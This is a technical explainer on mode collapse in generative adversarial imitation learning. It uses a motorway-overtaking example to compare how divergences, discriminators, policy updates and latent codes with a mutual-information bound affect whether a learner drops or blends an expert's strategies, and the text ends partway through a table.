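# Mode collapse in generative adversarial imitation learning and the use of latent codes to prevent it

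## Imitating an expert who has more than one strategy

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a machine-learning method that trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or car, to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert at work. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. A classifier compares the agent's behaviour with the recordings, and the agent earns reward only when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. The recordings often show several ways of doing the same task, because they come from several people or because one person's choices vary. GAIL then tends to reproduce one of the ways and lose the rest, or to mix them into something that nobody demonstrated. The usual remedy is to give the agent an extra input, called a latent code, meant to select one way of behaving.

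A driver in the middle lane of a motorway comes up behind a slower car. The state is the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the two cars and the edges of the road. The action is what the driver does in that state, such as turning the steering wheel to some angle and pressing the pedals with some force. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Each action leads to a new state, in which the driver acts again. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a recorded trajectory of the expert, here the driver, is a demonstration. If the driver passes on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, the expert has two strategies, or modes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the same situation to illustrate an expert with several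 valid ways to act in one state.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to imitate this driver is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded state is an input, and the expert's action in that state is the correct output. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of $\log \pi(a|s)$ over all recorded pairs. Behaviour cloning needs no simulator or trial and error.

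Behavior cloning trains the policy on states from the expert's driving, but the policy later meets states that result from its own driving. If the cloned driver steers a little too wide, the car ends up closer to the barrier than it was in any demonstration. The demonstrations don't show how to correct this, so the next action is likely to be worse. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that fitting the demonstrations guarantees a match with the expert only near the expert's own trajectories.

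*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, and the penalty per step is at most 1, its total penalty over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is roughly $T\epsilon$, and one early mistake can spoil every later step. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the bound allows ten bad steps, compared with a tenth of a step if each mistake affected only its own step. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state it reaches, and retrains on the enlarged data, so it works only while the expert is available to answer.

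Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can reduce the growth of error from quadratic to linear in the number of steps when the expert is deterministic and one policy serves for all time steps. For an expert who acts at random, such as a driver who may go either way from the same state, quadratic growth remains unavoidable in the worst case unless it is easy enough to recover from a bad action. For continuous actions such as steering, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system itself damps disturbances. Their theorem covers every algorithm that learns from the demonstrations alone, which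 excludes GAIL because it also tries its policy out in the environment.

Behaviour cloning has another fault, which comes directly from the expert's two strategies. If a left turn is −1, a right turn is +1, and the expert passes equally often on each side, a policy that outputs a single action and minimises squared error will output the average, 0, and drive straight into the car ahead. With 70% of the passes on the left, the average is −0.4, which may be no safer. A policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width centres it on the same average, because maximising its log-likelihood is the same problem as minimising squared error. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), a deterministic cloned policy produced such averaged trajectories on all four synthetic benchmarks and completed no run successfully.

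### How GAIL works

GAIL adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), an idea from image generation that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator, which turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. In theory, training ends when the generator's samples have exactly the same distribution as the data. In practice, GANs often suffer from mode collapse, which *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) defines as generating samples from only a few modes of the data. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, such as generating several pictures of the same dog, is common. On a toy dataset with several clusters, a generator produced one cluster at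 a time, moving to another as the discriminator learned to reject it. The tutorial explains collapse by the order in which the two networks are optimised. A generator that has to do well against the best possible discriminator must reproduce the whole distribution, but one that only has to beat the current discriminator does best by putting every sample on the single point which that discriminator rates most likely to be real. Training alternates small steps for each network, which does not clearly favour either order. GANs built on other divergences also collapse, so the tutorial rejects the common view that the cause is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure of distance between distributions that the original GAN minimises.

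In GAIL the policy takes the place of the generator, and state-action pairs take the place of images. What the policy has to match is the expert's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Here $P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount per step, a number below 1. Suppose the motorway driver starts behind the slower car and turns left half the time. The pair "behind the car, turn left" then has occupancy 0.5. Suppose also that the turn takes one step and leads to the left lane, where the driver always goes straight. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the pair "left lane, straight on" gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from that step. Among policies that depend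 only on the current state, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches such an expert's measure has copied the expert's policy.

Papers differ on what the discriminator's output means. For Ho and Ermon a value near 1 marks the policy's behaviour; for Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, it marks the expert's. In what follows, $D(s,a)$ is always the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. To convert a formula of Ho and Ermon's, replace their $D$ with $1-D$. The objective is then

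$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and the expectations sum over whole trajectories with the discount. $H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log\pi(a|s)]$ is the causal entropy, which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets its weight. Training goes round a loop:

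1. Roll out the current policy in the environment, usually a simulator, and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator by a gradient step that raises $D$ on pairs from the demonstrations and lowers it on pairs from the policy.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward $r(s,a) = -\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is high where the discriminator takes the pair for the expert's.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, making actions more probable if a high total reward followed them. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.
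5. Start again with the new policy.

GAIL needs reinforcement learning because the simulator sits between an action and its consequences, so gradients cannot pass from the discriminator straight back into the policy as they do into a GAN's generator. Reinforcement learning also credits an action for the rewards that come after it. A policy that has drifted towards the barrier therefore earns more reward by steering back to where the expert drives, a signal that behaviour cloning does not provide.

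For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is $D^* = \rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy. Suppose the expert passes on each side half the time and the policy passes on the left in 90% of its rollouts. For the turn to the left, $D^*$ is 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, and the reward is 0.44. For the turn to the right, $D^*$ is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the reward is 1.79. The policy therefore receives about four times as much reward on the side it neglects, provided that its rollouts still contain some passes on that side. With the best discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when the measures are equal.

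The entropy term is a weak safeguard for variety because it measures how random single actions are. A driver who always passes on the left but steers with a jittery hand can still have high entropy. Ho and Ermon also set $\lambda$ to zero in eight of their nine tasks, all except Reacher, which uses a simulated arm.

The form of the reward also affects how long the policy tries to make an episode last. Since $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, it favours staying in the episode, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) observes, while $\log D$ is never positive and favours ending it early. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) therefore uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$. When the expert has several strategies, this bias could lead the policy to favour one of them. For example, if the episode ends when the car is past and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, $-\log(1-D)$ gives about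 0.69 per step, so the slower way round earns more in total.

Ho and Ermon's results explain why GAIL became popular. On most of the harder physics simulations, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with almost every amount of data they tried. On a simulated humanoid it equalled the expert, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better only on Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations. But the demonstrations came from policies they had trained by reinforcement learning to optimise each task's cost function, and the comparison was based on that same cost, so it could not have revealed the loss of a strategy.

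### Dropping and blending

A policy that imitates an expert with several strategies can fail in two ways. In mode dropping, it reproduces only some of the strategies, as when the car always passes on the left. In blending, it mixes strategies and produces behaviour that the expert never showed. The mixing can happen within one action, as when the car steers down the middle, or within a trajectory, as when it sets off to the left and then cuts across to the right. Each action in such a trajectory may resemble something the expert did, even though the sequence does not.

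Both failures are called "mode collapse". Wang and colleagues use the term for dropping, the strict sense inherited from GANs, while Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use it for averaging over strategies (blending). Outside GAIL, the term is also ambiguous. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* uses "complete collapse" for blending, while the collapse reported in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) is dropping. The latter work trained diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, to push a T-shaped block to a target it can reach by turning clockwise or counterclockwise. Every training batch contained equal numbers of both directions, yet with each of ten random seeds, the policy turned the block the same way in nearly all its runs, and that direction varied with the seed.

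A task score can reveal that a learner is averaging between strategies, but it can miss the loss of a strategy. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives an example in which the learner interpolates between ways round an obstacle and drives into it. A count of crashes would reveal this failure. But a car that always passes safely on the left would score perfectly, and the lost strategy would show up only if someone counted the passes on each side. The paper also argues that one strategy is enough to solve the task in many settings, and that recovering all of them would be too slow. This is a fair point for a robot that only has to get past the obstacle, but a simulation of how people drive is wrong if nobody passes on the right, however few crashes it has.

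### Latent codes and mode recovery

A latent code is an additional input $c$ to the policy, which becomes $\pi(a|s,c)$. In the driving example, $c$ could take the values 1 and 2. The code usually stays fixed for a whole trajectory, so that the car keeps to one side once it has started. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017), a method whose experiments include passing in a driving simulator, likewise treats the demonstrations as coming from a mixture of expert policies. Something unrecorded, such as the driver's habits, selects one of these policies, which then produces the actions. The demonstrations are not labeled with their codes. Adding the input is not enough, because training can produce a policy that ignores $c$, as Li and colleagues note.

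The codes are meant to produce mode recovery, which requires coverage, separation and competence. Coverage means that every strategy of the expert appears among the policy's trajectories, separation means that each strategy has its own code, and competence means that the policy carries out each strategy well. A policy can meet some of these requirements and miss the rest. If it passes on either side at random under both codes, it has coverage without separation. If code 1 gives a close pass on the left and code 2 a wide pass on the left, the codes are easy to tell apart but the right side is missing. If code 1 sends the car left into the barrier and code 2 sends it right into the verge, an observer could always identify the code from the trajectory, but the policy carries out neither strategy competently.

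*Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) treats not averaging the expert's modes and covering all of them as two distinct challenges. When latent codes produce visibly different behaviours, it is easy to overlook whether each one is competent. In experiments for *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022), Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues found that earlier latent-variable methods did not imitate the individual modes properly.

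Mode recovery in this sense does not depend on how often each strategy occurs. A policy with one good code for each side recovers both modes whether the expert went left in half of the demonstrations or in nine out of ten. Matching the expert's frequencies would also require sampling the codes in the right proportions.

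## What theory says about how GAIL loses strategies

Researchers disagree about which failure to expect from GAIL. Wang and colleagues call the method "inherently mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on some of the expert's strategies and drops the others. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* classes it as mode-covering, meaning that it spreads over all the strategies and fills in the space between them. Both accounts rest on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises when its discriminator is the best possible. A small example shows that minimising this divergence can lead to either failure, but leads to neither when the learner can copy the expert. GAIL loses strategies for other reasons, which lie in the policy, the discriminator and the way training updates them.

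### Three divergences and one driver

Let $p$ be the expert's distribution and $q$ the learner's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the distance between them, comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Forward KL averages over what the expert does. It is infinite if the learner never does something the expert sometimes does, but behaviour the expert never shows increases it only by taking probability away from the expert's strategies. Reverse KL averages over what the learner does, so it is infinite if the learner sometimes does something the expert never does, while missing one of the expert's strategies adds only a finite amount. Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

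The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$$

It treats the two distributions alike and never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The expert driver passes a slower car on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and never drives into it, so the expert's distribution over left, middle and right is (½, 0, ½). A learner that always goes left has the distribution (1, 0, 0), and the midpoint of the two is (¾, 0, ¼). The expert's term in the Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½ × (½ log ⅔ + ½ log 2) = 0.072 and the learner's is ½ × log(4/3) = 0.144, so the divergence is 0.216. The table gives the same calculation for other learners.

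| Learner | Left, middle, right | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | ½, 0, ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| Uses both sides, crashes a third of the time | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.405 | infinite | 0.132 |
| Uses both sides, crashes half the time | ¼, ½, ¼ | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 |
| Always crashes | 0, 1, 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.693 |

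If the expert passes on the left and right equally often, a car that crashes on every third run but otherwise copies the expert is a better imitation by JS divergence than one that always passes safely on the left. The order reverses once the car crashes on more than half of its runs. The two tie at one half because the divergence is symmetric. Dropping strategies that make up a share $d$ of the expert's behaviour gives the same divergence as spending a share $d$ of the time on behaviour the expert never shows, provided that the remaining behaviour keeps its proportions. Dropping a rare strategy therefore increases the divergence only slightly. If the expert passes on the right only one time in ten, always passing on the left gives a divergence of 0.036.

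"Mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" describe what a learner does when it cannot match the expert. When it can, a perfect match gives a value of zero under all three divergences, while always going left gives 0.693 even under reverse KL. The JS divergence is also convex in the learner's occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so there is no suboptimal local minimum over occupancy measures where training could get stuck. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, point out that adversarial imitation of this kind converges to the expert's state-action distribution if every iteration finds the optimal discriminator, by the same proof that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for GANs.

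Neither side of the dispute can therefore rely on the JS divergence alone. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on generative models to support their claim that optimising it leads to mode seeking, and do not prove it themselves. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* is less firm in its detailed discussion than in its introduction. The discussion says that the JS divergence may be either mode seeking or mode covering, depending on the environment, the demonstrations and where the optimisation starts.

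### A bandit and a gridworld

The paper tests this claim on two tasks small enough for exact calculation. One is a bandit, a task with a single state and a single choice, here among actions $a$, $b$ and $c$. The expert picks $a$ and $b$ half the time each and never picks $c$. The learner may use only three policies: A always picks $a$, B always picks $b$, and M picks $a$ and $b$ with probability 0.28 each and $c$ with probability 0.44. The experiment computes each policy's exact divergence from the expert and selects the policy with the smallest. Reverse KL selects A, which uses a single strategy. Forward KL and JS select M, which takes the bad action, $c$, almost half the time.

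This result depends heavily on M's 0.44 probability of picking $c$. By the formula above, M has a JS divergence of 0.184 and A has 0.216. They would tie if M picked $c$ half the time, which would lower its probability for each good action from 0.28 to 0.25. Below 0.25, minimizing JS would select a single strategy too. The paper's plot of the divergences against this setting agrees, with JS lying between the other two. The experiment shows that GAIL's divergence can favour blending when the learner cannot copy the expert.

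The other task is a three-by-three grid with an undesirable cell in the centre, which the expert avoids by going left or right at the start. Actions go wrong with probability 0.14 for control and 0.15 for movement. A search through all the policies the learner may use gives the same pattern. The best policy under reverse KL turns right, while the best under forward KL or JS goes straight up into the centre.

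In practice, learners do not search exhaustively, so the paper also tests policies trained by gradient steps against a learned discriminator. In the bandit, a single number now controls all three probabilities. With reverse KL, the trained policy puts probability 0.77 on one of the expert's two actions. With JS it puts 0.41 on $a$, 0.37 on $b$ and 0.22 on $c$, and with forward KL 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. The policies trained on reverse KL tended to have a lower JS divergence than the policies trained on JS itself. A learner that succeeded in minimising JS could not have a higher JS divergence than another learner, which suggests that the result comes from the optimisation rather than the choice of divergence. The paper's tests on simulated robots used experts with one strategy, so they have no bearing on the dispute.

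The argument for reverse KL is partly about safety. When a learner cannot copy the expert, always turning left is a predictable failure on a route already in the demonstrations, whereas blending strategies produces behaviour nobody has checked. The argument is weaker when conditions change, because a car that has learned only to pass on the left has no alternative if roadworks close the left lane. Reverse KL also doesn't guarantee which strategy survives. According to the paper, that depends on the initial policy and the mixture of strategies in the data. Keeping only a strategy with share $s$ gives a reverse KL divergence of $\log(1/s)$, which is 0.105 for a strategy found in 90% of the demonstrations and 2.30 for one found in 10%. Keeping the common strategy therefore gives a lower divergence even if that strategy is the careless one.

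The paper also proposes two algorithms for reverse KL that, like DAgger, query the expert for actions in the states the learner reaches. For one of them, it proves that after many iterations some policy has a reverse KL of at most $T\left((1+1/c)\,\delta + \epsilon\right)$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $\delta$ is the error in estimating the ratio between learner and expert, $\epsilon$ is the error due to the limits of the policy class, and $c$ is the smallest probability that the expert gives to any action in any state. When the middle action is dangerous, such as steering into the car ahead, an expert who would never take it has $c = 0$, so the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing.

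### Policies with a single peak

In continuous control, a policy commonly outputs a Gaussian, a bell curve with one peak, for each state. No single Gaussian can match an expert who sometimes steers hard left and sometimes hard right from the same state. The learner can only approximate the expert, and the choice of divergence affects which approximation it learns.

Which failure results depends on the width of the bell curve. Let −1 be a left turn and +1 a right turn, and suppose that the car clears the obstacle if the steering goes beyond 0.5 on either side. The expert always clears it. Compare a policy centred on 0 with one centred on the left turn, over the same three outcomes as before:

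- With a standard deviation of 1, the central policy crashes 38% of the time and has a JS divergence of 0.156. The policy aimed left has 0.185, so blending has the lower divergence.
- With a standard deviation of 0.5, the central policy crashes 68% of the time and has 0.330. The policy aimed left has 0.246, so dropping the right side is now better.

The expert and the divergence are the same whether the policy blends strategies or drops some of them. A policy that starts wide and narrows during training could therefore move from blending to dropping without any change in its objective.

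The Gaussian's limits matter less if the choice is spread over several steps. Its mean depends on the state, so a policy can start on a nearly straight course, drift slightly to one side by chance, and then steer further to that side. Over many runs, the policy uses both sides even though each action comes from a single-peaked distribution. This works only if the task doesn't force the policy to commit to a side in a single step.

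The averaging that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call "mode collapse" also comes from the policy class, because the policy's action distribution has only one peak. They attribute it to an assumption in GAIL that all demonstrations come from one behaviour mode, but GAIL's objective contains no such assumption, since its solution has as many modes as the expert. The single peak explains averaging but not mode dropping, which must have a different cause.

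### What the discriminator misses

The calculations so far assume the best possible discriminator. A trained one gives only a lower bound on the divergence, and the bound can be loose if the network cannot represent the best classifier. As an extreme case, suppose the discriminator receives the distance between the two cars but not which side the passing car is on. It then cannot distinguish a policy that always passes on the left from the expert. Its output is one half everywhere and the estimated divergence is zero, so training does not push the policy to pass on the right as well.

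Even a large network has to learn from samples. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, point out that the ratio between the two distributions is hard to estimate in high-dimensional problems, especially in regions that the current policy or the expert does not visit. A strategy that the policy has dropped lies in such a region. Demonstrations can also be too few to contain every strategy. One that the expert uses 10% of the time has a 12% chance of being missing from a set of 20 demonstrations, and if it is missing, the discriminator will learn to classify it as the imitator's behavior.

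An appendix to *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* shows that an estimate of the divergence made only from the learner's samples misses the contribution of regions the learner never visits. For the car that always goes left, 0.173 of the 0.216 nats comes from the right side, so such an estimate would miss four fifths of the divergence. In GAIL, the discriminator is trained on the expert's passes on the right. But the policy learns only from rewards on its own rollouts, so it receives no reward for passing on the right unless it attempts to.

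When the discriminator is overconfident, $D$ can approach 1 and the reward $-\log(1-D)$ rises without limit, so a small change in the discriminator's output can cause a large change in the policy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a proof that gradients can explode in this way when the policy is deterministic, and a remedy that caps the reward at a threshold. Wang and colleagues also cap the reward. But a cap makes neglected strategies harder to recover, because a very high reward draws the policy back to them. If the car passes on the left 99% of the time, the best discriminator gives a pass on the right a reward of 3.93, and a cap of 2 would remove almost half of that.

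### How updates entrench a habit

If the discriminator is perfect and the policy can represent both sides, the rewards favour the neglected side, but the policy may not learn from them.

Let the policy have one adjustable number, which sets the probability $x$ of passing on the left through the usual S-shaped logistic function. The ordinary policy gradient, averaged over rollouts, is

$$x(1-x)\,(r_L - r_R)$$

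where $r_L$ and $r_R$ are the rewards for the two sides. At $x = 0.9$ the rewards are the 1.79 for the right and 0.44 for the left found earlier, and the gradient towards the right has size 0.12. At $x = 0.99$ the reward on the right has risen to 3.93, but the size of the gradient has fallen to 0.035. At $x = 0.999$ the reward is 6.22 and the gradient 0.006. The reward for the neglected side grows slowly, like a logarithm, while the chance of trying that side shrinks in proportion, so the correction fades as the need for it grows.

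Trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm that Ho and Ermon used, rescales the gradient. In this one-number example, the rescaling cancels the factor $x(1-x)$, so on average the correction no longer fades. But it cannot help when a batch contains no passes on the right, which happens 82% of the time with $x = 0.99$ and 20 rollouts per update. All the rewards in such a batch are positive and come from passes on the left, so a plain policy-gradient step makes the left still more probable. Subtracting the average reward, a standard technique, removes that push but supplies no information about the right. Once a strategy is rare enough, its recovery therefore depends on chance. This argument does not depend on a discriminator, so reinforcement learning on a fixed reward could lose strategies in the same way.

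Large updates create the opposite danger. For a fixed discriminator, the expected reward is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, and without an entropy term some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum. At $x = 0.9$ the policy with the highest reward always passes on the right. If training went all the way to that policy, the next discriminator would reward passing on the left, and the policy would swing back, like the GAN in Goodfellow's tutorial that moved from cluster to cluster. Arenz and Neumann explain more generally that the discriminator's reward is specific to the current policy and soon becomes invalid if the policy changes too greedily. Proofs of convergence for adversarial methods therefore assume small updates. In practice the discriminator also gets only a few training steps each time, so it may lag behind the policy.

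Wang and colleagues also describe policy gradients as mode-seeking, separately from the divergence, and these mechanisms give that claim some support. But the claim concerns training with limited samples and does not follow from GAIL's objective, and their paper has no theorem on how often or how fast a strategy disappears. In later experiments, GAIL baselines have both dropped and blended strategies, which is consistent with causes that vary with the policy and the task.

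### Changing the divergence

If the divergence mattered most, replacing it should change the outcome. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried this by expressing several imitation methods as ways of minimising different divergences. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a close relative of GAIL, uses the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$. With the optimal discriminator, this equals $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, and its average over the policy's behaviour is minus the reverse KL. This reward is also the fix described above for GAIL's episode-length bias, so applying that fix also switches the method to a mode-seeking divergence.

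Ghasemipour and colleagues then built a forward-KL version, FAIRL, by changing only the reward. They compared it with AIRL and behaviour cloning on four simulated walking and running tasks with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. On the four-legged Ant with four demonstrations, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. Across the tasks, AIRL and FAIRL did about equally well and far better than cloning, although AIRL is mode-seeking and FAIRL is mode-covering. They conclude that adversarial methods outperform cloning mainly because they match the states the expert visits. They leave open whether mode-seeking is an advantage, and note that testing this would require experts with several modes.

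Their formulas also show that training with a "mode-covering" objective can move a policy away from a mode. FAIRL's reward is $-u\log u$, with $u = \rho_E/\rho_\pi$. For the policy that passes on the left 90% of the time, $u$ is 5 on the right and 0.56 on the left, so the reward is −8.0 on the right and 0.33 on the left. A policy-gradient step that treats these rewards as fixed moves the policy further to the left, away from the strategy it rarely uses, even though the average reward correctly equals minus the forward KL.

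The form of the reward also matters for GAIL. Ghasemipour and colleagues, referring to the $\log D$ variant, observe that GAIL's reward only discourages the policy from exceeding the expert's frequency anywhere and does not draw it to places it neglects. At $x = 0.99$, this variant gives the right side an advantage of 1.07 over the left, and the advantage can never exceed $\log 3$, or 1.10. With Ho and Ermon's $-\log(1-D)$, the advantage is 3.52 at the same point and keeps growing as $x$ approaches 1.

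*f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) chooses the divergence during training. A third network, alongside the policy and the discriminator, searches the family of f-divergences, which includes forward KL, reverse KL and JS, for the one that gives the largest discrepancy between learner and expert. On a simulated walker, the resulting policies earned 80–95% of the expert's return, against 30–70% for GAIL and for the reverse-KL method from *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. This shows that reverse KL does not reliably improve on GAIL, but it is little evidence about lost strategies, because the experts in all six tasks were policies trained to maximise a reward and Zhang and colleagues scored the learners by return. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (Arumugam, Dey and colleagues, 2020) studied a harder setting, where the demonstrations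 contain no actions, and found that minimising f-divergences by reinforcement learning is prone to numerical instability.

### Matching steps without matching trajectories

A learner can reach zero divergence and still behave unlike any expert. For example, a road might have two lanes that merge onto a narrow bridge and divide again on the far side. One expert takes the left lane before and after the bridge, another takes the right, and each supplies half of the demonstrations. On the bridge, both cars have the same position and speed, so the state does not show which lane they came from.

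Suppose a memoryless policy, one that depends only on the current state, chooses each side with probability one half at both forks. If each stage lasts one step and the discount is 0.9, the policy and the experts have identical occupancy measures: 0.5 for each turn at the first fork, 0.45 for driving in each lane, and 0.405 for each turn at the second fork. The best discriminator therefore outputs one half everywhere. But the policy produces left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right trajectories in equal numbers, so half of its trajectories switch from one expert to the other on the bridge, which no expert did. The JS divergence between the policy's and the experts' distributions over whole trajectories is 0.216, the same as for the learner that crashes half the time.

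*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* proves that, for any f-divergence, the divergence between state-action distributions is at most the divergence between trajectory distributions, because pooling the steps discards their order. For forward KL, the gap is the divergence between the expert's and the policy's distributions over trajectories through a given state-action pair, averaged over the expert's pairs. Here, given any pair, the other half of the policy's trajectory has two equally likely versions, only one of which matches an expert's, so the gap is $\log 2$.

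The example does not contradict the rule that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one memoryless policy, because the pair of experts, taken together, is not memoryless. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe such an expert as a weighted set of policies, one of which is drawn at random at the start of each episode and followed to the end. They add that these mixtures can produce more state-action distributions than memoryless policies can. That may be true for a restricted class, such as deterministic policies, but it is false if memoryless policies may act at random. The average of two occupancy measures is itself an occupancy measure, and dividing each state-action pair's value by the total for its state gives a memoryless policy that produces it. GAIL can therefore always match such a mixture step by step, but the match never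 guarantees that the learner has kept the strategies separate.

Comparing whole trajectories would reveal the switching, but it makes learning harder. Arenz and Neumann explain that the reward would then arrive only for a complete trajectory, while standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for a reward at each step. Adversarial imitation therefore usually compares single steps or transitions.

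A latent code that stays fixed for the whole trajectory could supply the missing memory, because a policy with a code for each expert can take the same side at both forks. However, GAIL's discriminator scores state-action pairs one at a time, and the switching policy already matches the experts' pairs perfectly, so using the code would not improve the objective.

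## How a mutual-information term ties codes to behaviour, and what it guarantees

Plain GAIL gives a policy no reason to use its latent code. The discriminator compares the expert's occupancy measure with the policy's average over the codes,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_c p(c)\,\rho_\pi(s,a \mid c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the prior, the distribution from which training draws the codes. If two codes are equally likely, a policy with one code for each side has the same average as a policy that picks a side at random under both, and so the same value of the objective. Kobayashi, Horii and colleagues (2019), in *Situated GAIL*, give the discriminator the code as well, but their method needs demonstrations that already carry a label for the task.

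The problem and its usual remedy both come from image generation. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) split the random input of a GAN's generator into ordinary noise and a small code meant to capture the main differences between images. They pointed out that the generator can satisfy the GAN objective while producing the same distribution of images for every code, so they also rewarded it for mutual information between the code and the image. On handwritten digits, an ordinary GAN with a ten-valued code made almost no use of the code. With the extra reward, each value mostly corresponded to one digit, and using the code to classify digits gave an error of 5%.

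### A lower bound on the information

For a trajectory $\tau$, the mutual information is

$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) - H(c \mid \tau)$$

where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the trajectory and $H(c \mid \tau)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Two equally likely codes have $H(c) = \ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. If the code settles which side the car takes, the trajectory removes all of that uncertainty and the mutual information is 0.693. If each code produces its own side in only 90% of rollouts, it is 0.368, and if the policy ignores the code, it is zero.

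Calculating $H(c \mid \tau)$ requires the posterior $P(c \mid \tau)$, the true probability of each code given the trajectory. This is hard to compute and changes with every policy update. InfoGAN and InfoGAIL therefore train a code predictor $Q$ to approximate it. Writing $\log P$ as $\log Q + \log(P/Q)$ and averaging gives

$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \tau)] + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid \tau))\big]$$

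The last term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

$$L_I(\pi,Q) = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \tau)] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;\tau)$$

*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) credits this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). The gap between the bound and the mutual information equals the omitted KL term, so the bound is tight when $Q$ equals the posterior. The bound is easy to estimate by drawing a code, rolling out the policy with it, and looking up the probability that $Q$ gives to that code.

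With three equally likely codes, $H(c)$ is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, and the bound can go no higher. A predictor that is right 90% of the time, and that gives its guess a probability of 0.9 and the other two codes 0.05 each, reaches $1.10 + 0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.05 = 0.70$. The bound also depends on how confident the predictor is:

| Predictor for three codes | Value of the bound (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always right, with full confidence | 1.10 |
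| Right 90% of the time, gives its guess 0.9 | 0.70 |
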